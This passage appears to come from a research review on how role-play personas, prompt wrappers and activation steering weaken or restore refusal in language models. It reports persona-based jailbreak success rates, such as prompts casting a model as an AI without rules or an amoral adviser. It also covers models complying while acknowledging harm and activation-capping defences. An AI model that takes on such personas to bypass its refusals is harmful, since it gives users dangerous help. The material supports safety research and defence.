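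| Persona | scenario and response instructions | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Without a persona, reversing the effect of the scenario or the response instructions made all four models less likely to comply. With a persona, reversing the scenario's effect reduced compliance much less in every model except Gemma. Reversing the persona's effect barely changed compliance in either Qwen model. The persona may change each request differently, which an average would not capture, or it may act mainly after the reply has begun.

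The edits were not very specific to harmful requests. Reversing the scenario's effect without a persona raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma at least, the vector seems to have pushed the model towards refusing in general, as adding an ordinary refusal direction also does.

Copying activations from the same request was more selective. In Llama, the team copied the outputs of three attention heads from a prompt without the scenario into the matching prompt with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points and refusal rose by 62.8, while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. The copied outputs can vary by request, whereas a steering vector is the same for every request. But Llama's replies to harmless requests in this scenario were mostly useless even before the edit, so the test could not show whether the edit preserves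 helpful answers.

It is unclear what the three heads respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts with these two instructions changed compliance, but so did copying them between prompts that worded the instruction to analyse differently.

### Persona and refusal directions in different architectures

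Bosco and Srinivasan studied a more openly hostile kind of role-play, in which the prompt tells the model to play an AI without rules. They computed a persona direction from how adding this role-play to harmful requests changes the model's activations, and compared it with each model's refusal direction.

| Model | Architecture | Where they measured | Cosine between persona and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
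| Falcon-Mamba-7B | state-space | new layer output | −0.30 |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | state-space | new layer output | −0.30 |
| RWKV-6 | recurrent | new layer output | −0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | attention output | +0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | transformer | attention output | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | residual stream | +0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | transformer | residual stream | +0.74 |

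In the models without attention, the role-play wrapper moved activations away from refusal. In the transformers' residual streams, it moved them towards refusal, perhaps because the wrapper itself sounds harmful, but Mistral still complied with most of the role-play requests. A wrapper can therefore get a model to comply without lowering the projection onto this refusal direction. However, directions from the residual stream steered poorly in these experiments and may not be the best measure of refusal.

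The results in the table differ in where the researchers measured the cosine, as well as in architecture. In the transformers, it was close to zero at the attention output, before the model adds that output to the residual stream. For Llama's residual stream, a separate comparison gave 0.52 instead of 0.65.

The positive cosines are compatible with the shrinking contrasts in the professional wrappers. Bosco and Srinivasan measured how a wrapper shifts harmful requests, while Chowdhury and colleagues measured the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, which cancels any shift they share. A wrapper could move all requests towards refusal and still reduce the difference between them.

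### Refusals that turn into compliance

Adding Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction worked less well against personas than against other kinds of framing. It cut unsafe replies from 87.0 to 16.5 per cent when the prompt presented the request as fiction, but only from 81.5 to 30.0 per cent when it used a persona.

After the refusal direction was added, 169 of 200 replies to the persona prompts opened with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, compared with 13 before. At least 28 of those 169 replies then complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the persona in the prompt keeps influencing the model as it writes each new token. If so, measurements at the assistant-start tokens can miss part of how a character affects refusal.

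Adding the refusal direction and removing the persona direction together reduced unsafe replies more than either change alone. In Falcon-Mamba, with changes at a single layer, adding refusal left 38.0 per cent of replies unsafe, removing the persona left 79.5 per cent, and doing both left 17.5 per cent. With a stronger prompt that casts Mistral as an amoral adviser, 97.0 per cent of replies were unsafe before any change. Adding refusal lowered this to 77.0 per cent, removing the persona to 96.0 per cent, and doing both to 5.0 per cent.

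In Mistral, this combination worked with directions from the attention output but failed with those from the residual stream, where unsafe replies stayed at 100 per cent. The angle between the directions helps to explain the difference. If an experimenter adds one unit of refusal and then removes the component of that push along a persona direction with cosine $c$, the refusal that remains is

$$1 - c^2$$

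For this prompt, $c$ was 0.76 in the residual stream, so removing the persona there would also remove 58 per cent of the added refusal. At the attention output, $c$ was −0.02, so removing the persona would leave almost all of the added refusal.

On the prompts about an AI without rules, the combined edit lowered Mistral's unsafe replies only from 86.0 to 51.0 per cent, and it did not carry over to RWKV-6 or Zamba2. The results suggest that these personas do more than weaken the refusal direction, but their other effects seem to vary between models.

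### Whether the model still recognises the harm

An earlier study seems to conflict with the finding that the contrast survives at the request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) tracked the cosine similarity between a harmfulness direction and the activations at each token of a prompt and its reply. Many jailbreaks substantially lowered this similarity at the end of the instruction, which would mean the model represented the request as less harmful.

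The two studies measured different things, so both results can hold. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over the request's own tokens, whereas a measurement at the end of the instruction may come after the rest of the wrapper. They also compared harmful requests with harmless ones in the same wrapper. Suppose a wrapper lowers the harmfulness projection from 5 to 3 for a harmful request and from 1 to −1 for its harmless counterpart. The harmful request looks less harmful than it did without the wrapper, but the difference between the two requests is still 4.

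Ball and colleagues also found that the size of the drop in apparent harm did not clearly match how often a jailbreak succeeded. Making a request seem less harmful may help some jailbreaks, but it is unlikely to be the only way they work. This fits the results for the professional wrappers, where the contrast at the request was about as strong when the refusal was lost as when it survived.

Qin and colleagues (2026), whose work Chowdhury and colleagues cite, observed models complying with harmful requests in role-play even when they acknowledged the safety risk in their written reasoning. In those cases, a failure to notice the danger cannot explain the compliance. Letting a model reason first does not necessarily prevent harmful replies. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 still gave harmful replies to 91.1 per cent of AdvBench requests and 87.9 per cent of HarmBench requests placed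 in the professional wrappers.

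## How character directions affect refusal

A role-play wrapper changes more than the character, so its effect on refusal may not come from the character. Researchers can test a character's influence more directly by keeping the prompt fixed and moving the model's activations along a persona direction. Lu and colleagues used a direction for how closely a model resembles its default Assistant character, and Zhong and Li used one for how compliant the character is.

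### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, from editors and gamers to ghosts and oracles, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing each prompt with each question gave 1,200 replies per role.

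A language model judged how well each reply expressed the role, and the researchers discarded the replies that failed. They averaged the activations over every token of the remaining replies to get a role vector. They made separate vectors for replies in which the model fully became the character and replies in which it still identified as an AI, so one role could have two vectors. For the default Assistant, they averaged the activations on replies to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with one that told the model to behave normally.

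Principal component analysis then gave the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was near the reviewer end, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other nine leading components, it was at least 27 per cent of the way in from either end. The main difference among these characters is therefore how much they resemble the Assistant.

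Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis itself as a difference in means at each layer:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h_k$$

Here $\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_K$ are the vectors for the fully adopted roles. At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. The researchers recommend the difference in means for other models, because the first component may not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

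A single axis leaves out much of how characters differ. Explaining 70 per cent of the variation among role vectors took 19 components in Llama 3.3, eight in Qwen and four in Gemma. Two characters can be equally far from the Assistant along that axis and still differ in whether they would help with a crime.

### Moving a model along the axis

To check that the axis affects character, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally played while still calling themselves AIs. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

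The team then tested persona-based jailbreaks, in which the system prompt assigns a character who is likely to help with harm, such as a cyberbully. They sampled 1,100 persona-question pairs from an existing dataset covering 44 categories of harm. The personas led to harmful replies in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the questions alone.

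This gap measures more than lost refusals, because some of the questions are harmful only when the character answers them. In one prompt, the persona is a business owner known for tax evasion, and the question is how to reduce overhead costs. Without the persona, a model has no reason to refuse and would probably give ordinary business advice.

That helps explain why steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much rarer but added few refusals. The steered Qwen's answer to the question about overhead costs was to negotiate better contracts with suppliers, which is a reasonable answer from the Assistant. But steering did not always restore refusals of plainly harmful questions. When Qwen was cast as a human trafficker and asked how it found targets, the steered model gave bland advice about recruitment and job interviews, without mentioning the crime. In that case, steering seems to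 have changed which character was speaking without triggering the Assistant's usual refusal.

In another example, Llama did refuse to explain how a private investigator could get into other people's accounts. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common each kind of reply was.

### Activation capping

Activation addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those already in the Assistant's normal range. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which moves only the activations whose projection onto the axis has fallen below a threshold $\tau$:

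$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis with length 1. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$. An activation of (0.5, 3) has a projection of 0.5, which is 1.5 below $\tau$, so capping adds 1.5 along $v$ and gives (2, 3). An activation of (3, 3) has a projection of 3, which is above $\tau$, so capping leaves it unchanged. Despite its name, capping sets a lower limit on the projection, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls it a floor.

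The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections from their 912,000 replies, a value close to the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at eight neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the last third of each model. With the best settings, harmful replies to the persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

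A 60 per cent reduction in harmful replies would lower a success rate of 65 to 89 per cent to about 26 to 35 per cent, still far above the rate for the questions alone. Returning a model to the Assistant's typical position on the axis therefore does not fully restore the Assistant's behaviour. The persona prompts may also act along other directions, or the cap may come too late to reverse changes made in earlier layers.

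In one case study, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen's projection onto the axis fell, and it answered a series of unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused in half of its replies to a question about obtaining a fake passport. With capping, Qwen still took on the role from the start, but it refused the harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives.

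The role-play instruction stayed in the conversation throughout, so its presence alone did not determine whether Qwen refused. Comparing questions within the uncapped conversation gives weaker evidence of this than comparing the capped and uncapped conversations, because the passport question may have been easier to refuse than the earlier ones.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

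Lu and colleagues also measured how well a model's position on the axis predicts harmful replies. The model first took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The farther its first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often its second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explains about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harm (the correlation squared). Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies near the Assistant end.

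Some of the remaining variation depends on which character the model plays. An angel and a demon are at similar distances from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon, so moving away from the Assistant does not simply switch safety off. The result does not show why the angel was safer. Playing an angel may leave the Assistant's refusal mechanism active, or the model may separately predict that an angel would decline. The measure also counts harmful replies rather than refusals, so the model may have redirected more questions as the angel instead of refusing them.

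Much of this arrangement of characters seems to predate post-training. The researchers ran in-character replies from the chat version of Gemma through the base model and recomputed the role vectors. For each role, the two models' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Because both models processed the same text, this shows that they represent the characters similarly, not that the base model would have written the same replies.

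Adding the Assistant Axis to base models also made their speakers describe themselves as friendlier and more helpful, and mention religious purposes less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits helpful and harmless human characters from pretraining. But none of the base-model tests included a harmful request, so they don't show whether the inherited part of the axis affects refusal.

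A model can also move away from the Assistant without a role-play prompt. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the three models stayed near the Assistant when helping with code but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or the nature of AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in much longer coding sessions and across 23 frontier models from ten organisations. It measured behaviour rather than activations, and the drift mainly affected identity and tone, so it gives little evidence about refusal.

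### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li tested refusal more directly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To compute a direction for a compliant persona, they asked the same 15 questions under two sets of system prompts. One set told the model to answer fully and directly, and the other told it to be evasive, suspicious and unhelpful. The direction is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token before the reply.

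The second set included instructions to refuse, so the direction partly represents a shift from refusing to answering and is not a neutral measure of character. Zhong and Li's evidence that such directions capture character comes from eight traits, such as hostile and patient, that did not include compliance. Steering along opposite traits had roughly opposite effects on a reply's tone.

They then compared the persona direction with the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis at layer 20.

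| Pair of directions | Cosine in Llama | Cosine in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis point slightly away from each other, so a push towards the Assistant would not directly raise the refusal signal. This fits the small increase in refusals that Lu and colleagues got from steering. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models. Zhong and Li also built their own version of the axis from 88 traits. They computed it from activations in the replies, but took the refusal direction from the token before the reply.

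In the main experiment, they added the persona vector at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, or ablated the persona direction at one layer. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Change to the activations | Llama refused | Llama harmful | Qwen refused | Qwen harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 69.0 | 5.1 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 42.2 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
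| Persona, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Persona, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 69.6 | 16.9 |
| Persona, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 70.0 | 18.5 |
| Persona, then ablated at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 28.1 | 40.9 |
| Persona, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 67.1 | 6.4 |
| Persona, then ablated at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 75.7 | 12.8 |
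| Persona, then ablated at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 38.3 | 27.8 |
| Persona, random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 32.3 | 30.4 |

Adding the persona almost eliminated Llama's refusals, but fewer than half of the replies were harmful. Zhong and Li put the remaining 56.2 per cent in their leftover category, "degenerate". Many of these replies may have been readable and harmless, since the steered model answered all 50 prompts coherently in a separate test with harmless requests.

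The persona removed refusals much more reliably than it produced harmful help. Even the replies counted as harmful may have contained little useful information. The steered Llama averaged 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a reply would help someone cause harm.

### Whether the layer tests show a gate

Zhong and Li conclude that the compliant persona gates refusal late in the model, after the refusal signal has formed. In the abstract on the conference's website, they write more cautiously that "personas can condition refusal". Much of their evidence about layers depends on where they injected the persona.

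Adding a vector at layer 20 cannot change how the first 20 layers process the prompt, so any refusal signal in those layers must stay intact. The experiment shows that a persona vector can suppress refusal after the signal has formed, but it doesn't show that a character normally suppresses refusal this way.

The result of ablating the persona at layer 20 follows almost directly from the method. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat v$ the persona direction with length 1 and $s$ the size of the injection, adding the persona and then ablating it gives

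$$(h + s\hat v) - \hat v\,\hat v^\top(h + s\hat v) = h - \hat v(\hat v^\top h)$$

The injection $s$ is gone, so the activation differs from the original only in lacking whatever persona component it had. Llama's refusal rate of 96.8 per cent therefore shows mainly that the model still refuses without the persona vector.

Ablation at layer 18 cannot remove the injection because it happens earlier, so its failure to restore refusal does not show that layer 18 is unimportant. The random direction is also a weak control, because ablating it leaves almost all of the persona vector in place.

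The results for layers 22 and 24 are more informative because the layers after the injection have processed it by then. In Llama, the persona lowered refusal by 95.8 percentage points. Ablation recovered 88 per cent of that loss at layer 22 and 50 per cent at layer 24. In Qwen, ablation recovered all of the loss at layer 22 but only 17 per cent at layer 24. Much of the persona vector's effect on refusal in Qwen therefore arises between these two layers, as does a substantial share of its effect in Llama.

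These layers may matter only because they come soon after the injection. Zhong and Li could test this by adding the persona at layer 5, 10 or 15 and ablating it at each later layer. If the loss of refusal became hard to reverse around layer 24 wherever the persona was added, the case for a late gate would be much stronger.

Qwen's figures need extra caution because the model refused only 69.0 per cent of requests before any intervention. Ablating the persona at layer 22 raised refusal to 75.7 per cent, slightly above this baseline, but harmful replies were still more than twice as common as before steering. The ablation therefore did not restore the model's original safety, which the refusal rate alone would not reveal.

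### Adding refusal before and after the persona

Comparing early and late refusal addition could show how the persona acts on the refusal signal. The persona might subtract a fixed amount from the signal or multiply it by a small number, as a gate does. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 3 and the model refuses when the signal is above 1. The table shows what happens when an experimenter adds 2 to the signal.

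| How the persona acts | Nothing added | 2 added before the persona acts | 2 added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 2.5 | 0.5, answers | 2.5, refuses | 2.5, refuses |
| Multiplies by 0.1 | 0.3, answers | 0.5, answers | 2.3, refuses |

Only the gate makes adding the refusal direction fail at early layers but work at later ones. Llama's results appear to match this, since adding it at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6 per cent, while adding it at later layers raised the rate to between 42.8 and 65.5 per cent.

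But early addition seems to have disrupted the replies in some other way. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 marked 98.1 per cent of them as unsafe, yet their average score for useful harmful information was only 0.01 out of 3, compared with 0.61 for the persona alone. These replies were neither refusals nor ordinary compliance. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate kind of failure, and left it out of their coherence test on harmless prompts. The failure of early addition to restore refusal is therefore weak evidence for a gate.

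The late additions provide better evidence that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones under the persona's influence. With both the persona and the late refusal direction added, neither model refused any of the 50 harmless prompts, but the models refused between 42.8 and 70.0 per cent of the harmful ones. Some difference between the two kinds of request must have survived the persona, though it may have been too weak to cause a refusal without the added refusal direction.

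### A steered trait and a prompted character

In these experiments, the system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant, and only the added vector pushed it towards compliance. A prompted character also has a voice, a history and aims, which the model can represent from its first layers onwards. Role-play wrappers weaken the contrast between harmful and harmless requests before the reply begins, and Chua and colleagues found a low refusal signal under a persona attack. Zhong and Li do not report how strong the refusal signal was after adding their persona vector, so it is unclear whether steering and prompting suppress refusal in the same way.

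A persona that comes from a prompt also seems harder to remove than one added as a vector. When Bosco and Srinivasan prompted Mistral to play an amoral adviser, removing the persona direction barely reduced unsafe replies. Zhong and Li could reverse nearly all of their persona's effect because they knew which vector they had added. A prompted character may affect refusal through many directions, and the experimenters have measured only one of them.

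In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) changed how often Llama 2 13B chat refused requests by altering its representation of the user. They computed vectors for traits such as selfishness and altruism and applied them at layer 13 of the model's 40 layers. They tested 100 requests, nearly all harmful, which a language model had reworded to sound less suspicious. The model answered 39 per cent of the requests without intervention and 52 per cent when the researchers subtracted the vector for a selfish user. Subtracting a refusal vector raised the rate only to about 42 per cent, but the difference of ten requests between the two methods could be due to chance.

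Changing the user's traits may have affected how the model interpreted the requests. The researchers inserted some of the altered activations into a second prompt that asked about the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish-user vector, the model described the motives more charitably. In one case, it said a request for misinformation was an attempt to create a fictional study that would encourage critical thinking. This effect may come before refusal, whereas Zhong and Li propose that a compliant persona acts after the refusal signal has formed.

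The selfish-user vector also closely resembled the refusal vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Part of this similarity came from the method. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built both vectors from answers to yes-or-no questions, and vectors based on the answer "Yes" tended to resemble one another whatever the questions were about. Subtracting the selfish-user vector had a modest effect on refusal, but in Zhong and Li's study, adding a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.18 nearly eliminated refusal. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a persona will affect refusal in a different model or experiment.

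### What nearly perpendicular directions show

Zhong and Li found low cosine similarities between the compliant persona direction and the refusal direction, which shows that the two are different. Ablating one removes only a little of the other at the layer where the experimenter intervenes.

A low cosine does not rule out direct cancellation, although Zhong and Li argue that it does. Even at a cosine of −0.18, injecting a large enough persona vector would push the refusal signal below the threshold. Zhong and Li do not report how the size of their injection compares with the difference in refusal signal between harmful and harmless requests.

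A simple control would be to remove the refusal component from the persona vector before adding it. Because the cosine between the persona vector and the refusal direction is −0.18, the edited vector would keep about 98 per cent of its length but would no longer lower the refusal signal at the point of injection. If refusals still disappeared, direct cancellation could not be the cause.

The compliant persona direction could also be another refusal direction with its sign reversed. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions at right angles to each other that each controlled refusal, and Zhong and Li computed their persona direction partly from instructions to refuse. Comparing the persona direction with one for a character who is obedient in harmless matters, such as a soldier following orders about uniforms, would help separate character from willingness to answer.

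Directions that are nearly perpendicular can still interact in later layers. Adding the compliant persona almost eliminated refusal in Llama, so the persona and refusal directions are not independent in their effects, whatever the mechanism. Similarly, the cosine of −0.118 between refusal and the Assistant Axis does not show that being the Assistant is irrelevant to refusing. An experimenter could test whether it matters by capping a model's activations along the axis during role-play and measuring the refusal signal in later layers. If the signal rose for harmful requests but not for harmless ones, the Assistant character would be contributing to refusal.

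## How refusal differs between characters and can be trained to hold across them

Lu and colleagues' comparison of the angel and the demon suggests that a model's refusal rate depends on which character it plays. Larger comparisons of models' replies show how much the rate varies, and some researchers have tried to reduce this variation through training.

### Fictional characters in long conversations

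Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models system prompts describing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The models were a small and a large version each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, the researchers ran every model without a character.

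Each model first held 102-round conversations in which the user either interviewed the character about its life or asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and at each point asked the 450 XSTest questions, which include both unsafe questions and harmless ones that sound alarming.

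| Stage of the conversation | Refusal of unsafe questions | Refusal of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Start, compared with no character | lower | higher |
| Later in an interview, compared with the start | higher | higher |
| Later in a task conversation, compared with the start | higher, but less so than in an interview | lower |

At the start, the characters refused fewer unsafe questions and more harmless ones. A gate that only weakened refusal would have lowered both rates, which suggests that the characters partly changed what the models refused. For example, Gemini playing Juno MacGuff, a sharp-tongued teenager, would not give Minnie Mouse's address because Juno doesn't hand out people's addresses. But these results are averages over eight characters, so some characters may simply have refused fewer questions of both kinds and others more.

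A lower refusal rate also doesn't mean that all the extra answers were harmful. When a user asked the model playing Michael Scott how to snipe a politician, it talked about exposing the politician's failings. The automated judge counted only explicit refusals, so it didn't count this reply as a refusal.

As the conversation went on, models playing a character refused unsafe questions more often, until they refused at about the same rate as models without a character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute this to the character fading. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's replies from the ordinary model's had fallen by 41 per cent. A model playing Lestat at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after a long interview it refused the same question in the Assistant's usual wording.

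Fading characters can't fully explain why the models refused unsafe questions more often, because characters faded faster in task conversations but these refusals rose more in interviews. Long interviews may have made the models more cautious in general, since they also refused harmless questions more often. The task conversations are better evidence of a return to the Assistant, because refusals of unsafe questions rose while refusals of harmless ones fell.

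The gap in unsafe refusals between characters and the ordinary model narrowed by about 5 percentage points with each step up through three model size classes, but it remained even in Gemini.

### Personality traits and harmful replies

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 25 personas from the Big Five personality traits instead of using famous characters. The traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then gave four models about 380 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to label the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies for some of the personas when set through the system prompt.

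| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3.3 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Kind (high agreeableness) | 2.7 | 7.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Conscientious and kind | 3.7 | 12.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Unkind (low agreeableness) | 11.3 | 20.8 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Anxious (high neuroticism) | 31.3 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 33.8 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 41.4 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 47.0 |
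| Narcissistic | 35.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| Psychopathic | 27.6 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 48.3 |

The personas ranked similarly in all four models, and correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. This fits the per-character account, because models from different developers probably learned about people from similar text. But the gated account could also explain it, if some characters weaken a shared refusal mechanism more than others.

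Some results are hard to explain by how a person with the persona's traits would behave. In Llama, the anxious persona gave almost three times as many harmful replies as the unkind one, although it isn't obvious why anxious people would be more willing to help with a crime. The traits' effects also did not combine simply. In Gemma, a conscientious, kind and calm persona gave harmful replies to 47.8 per cent of requests, compared with 12.3 per cent for a conscientious and kind one and 14.5 per cent for one that was only calm.

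The name of a persona can matter too. The Machiavellian and narcissistic personas had identical trait scores, but in Llama 23.5 per cent of the Machiavellian persona's replies were harmful, compared with 35.0 per cent of the narcissistic persona's. In Gemma the order reversed, with 51.3 per cent for the Machiavellian persona and 39.9 per cent for the narcissistic one.

Adding five harmless example exchanges in the persona's voice reduced the average rate of harmful replies from 17.3 to 5.9 per cent in Llama and from 31.6 to 2.8 per cent in Gemma, but the reduction was much smaller in the Qwen models. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the persona, the team gave Llama five neutral exchanges and no persona description. The rate of harmful replies was then 2.8 per cent, slightly below the 3.3 per cent without examples or a persona. Harmless conversation may therefore make a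 model safer even while it stays in character, which could also help explain the rise in refusals during interviews.

However, this control may not have been free of personas. The team ran it 25 times, once in place of each persona, supposedly with the same neutral format. In the run that replaced the careless persona, 9.1 per cent of replies were harmful, compared with 0.6 per cent in the run that replaced the conscientious and kind persona. Identical prompts should have given almost identical results, so the prompts probably still differed.

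### Setting a persona by prompt or by steering

The personas ranked differently when Li, Yang and colleagues set them by activation steering instead of by prompt. For each trait, they computed the difference in mean activation between the two sides of 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, scaled it to length 1 and added it at eight layers. The share of Llama's replies that were harmful as the conscientious and kind persona rose from 3.7 per cent with a prompt to 81.8 per cent with steering, the highest rate of any steered persona.

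The table compares the two methods for single traits in Llama, along with each trait direction's average cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Prompted high | Prompted low | Steered high | Steered low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.090 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 5.4% | 41.4% | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 5.6% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 62.5% |
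| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 31.3% | 5.9% | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The researchers suggest that steering towards conscientiousness reduces refusal because the conscientiousness direction points slightly away from the refusal direction. The same reasoning helps explain why, for every trait except extraversion, the end pointing away from refusal produced more harmful replies. Extraversion's cosine with the refusal direction is close to zero.

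But the cosine can't explain why steering towards either end of any trait raised the rate of harmful replies above the neutral 3.8 per cent. If conscientiousness points away from refusal, carelessness points towards it, so steering towards carelessness should have reduced harmful replies. Much of the increase may instead come from disruption to the model's activations, which steering in random directions can also cause.

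Steering moved the activations three to five times as far from their usual values as prompting did. At layers 21 to 23, the cosine similarity between a prompted persona's activations and the steered version's fell below 0.2. The team checked that, in harmless replies, steering at this strength expressed the traits about as strongly as the prompts did. So the same visible personality can come with very different activations, and experiments that steer towards a persona, including Zhong and Li's, may not show what happens when a prompt assigns it.

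Steering had almost no effect on safety in Gemma. The average rate of harmful replies was 10.8 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for the neutral prompt, and it hardly varied between personas. The researchers suggest that Gemma's safety is robust to this kind of steering. A vector of length 1 may instead have been too small to affect Gemma, since the team matched steering strength to prompting strength only in Llama.

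### A character can make a model refuse more

The kind persona was slightly safer than the neutral assistant in Llama and Gemma but less safe in both Qwen models, so a good character does not reliably strengthen refusal. A character whose job is safety strengthens it more clearly. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, the "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusal on JailbreakBench by 17.7 percentage points with its longest description and by 8.9 points with its shortest.

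The safety persona could also stop the model from adopting another character. When a user told Qwen2.5-7B to play an AI without restrictions, it normally did, but with the safety persona in its system prompt, it refused to play the role. A longer description may work better because it makes the character more vivid, or because it contains more instructions about safety.

In models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the refusal rate stayed at zero with every persona. The study concludes that this training had removed the models' safety behaviour, leaving nothing for a persona to strengthen. That would fit the gated account, since a gate has no effect if the mechanism it controls is gone. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues found refusal rates of 30 to 39 per cent in two models of this kind, so the zero rate may depend on which requests were used or how the responses were scored.

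### Training a model to refuse whatever the persona

A developer could try to remove these differences by training a model on many personas. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this with self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve in turn. The attacker searches for persona descriptions that make the model comply with harmful requests. The defender then trains the model on those personas, and the attacker searches again using the new version.

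The central part of the training compares the model's replies to a harmful request $q$ with and without a persona $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible reply, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. Suppose there were only two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and the model refused with a probability of 0.95 without a persona. If a persona lowered this to 0.2, the loss would be

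$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.2} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.8} \approx 1.34$$

If the probability of refusal with the persona rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.02. Training uses the reply without a persona as a fixed target, so the model can't lower the loss by becoming less safe in its ordinary role.

The team justifies this loss with an upper limit on how much a reply can depend on the persona. But the limit uses the KL divergence with the persona's replies first, while the loss puts them second, and the two orders give different values. The researchers reversed the order in the loss so that the model would learn the full range of safe replies instead of a single one. The limit is therefore a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method works.

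They add two further losses, one to favour safe replies over harmful ones and one on ordinary tasks to limit over-refusal. The training data include 10,000 pairs of safe and harmful replies from 100 personas, another 10,000 pairs without personas, and 15,000 ordinary examples.

Li, Wen and colleagues report that the method greatly reduced the success of the attacker's best personas against Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B while preserving general ability. They also tested the models on DAN and WildJailbreak, two collections of jailbreak prompts, and CharacterEval, a role-playing benchmark. These tests matter because a model could learn to resist only the attacker's style of persona, or could become worse at role-playing while keeping its mathematics score.

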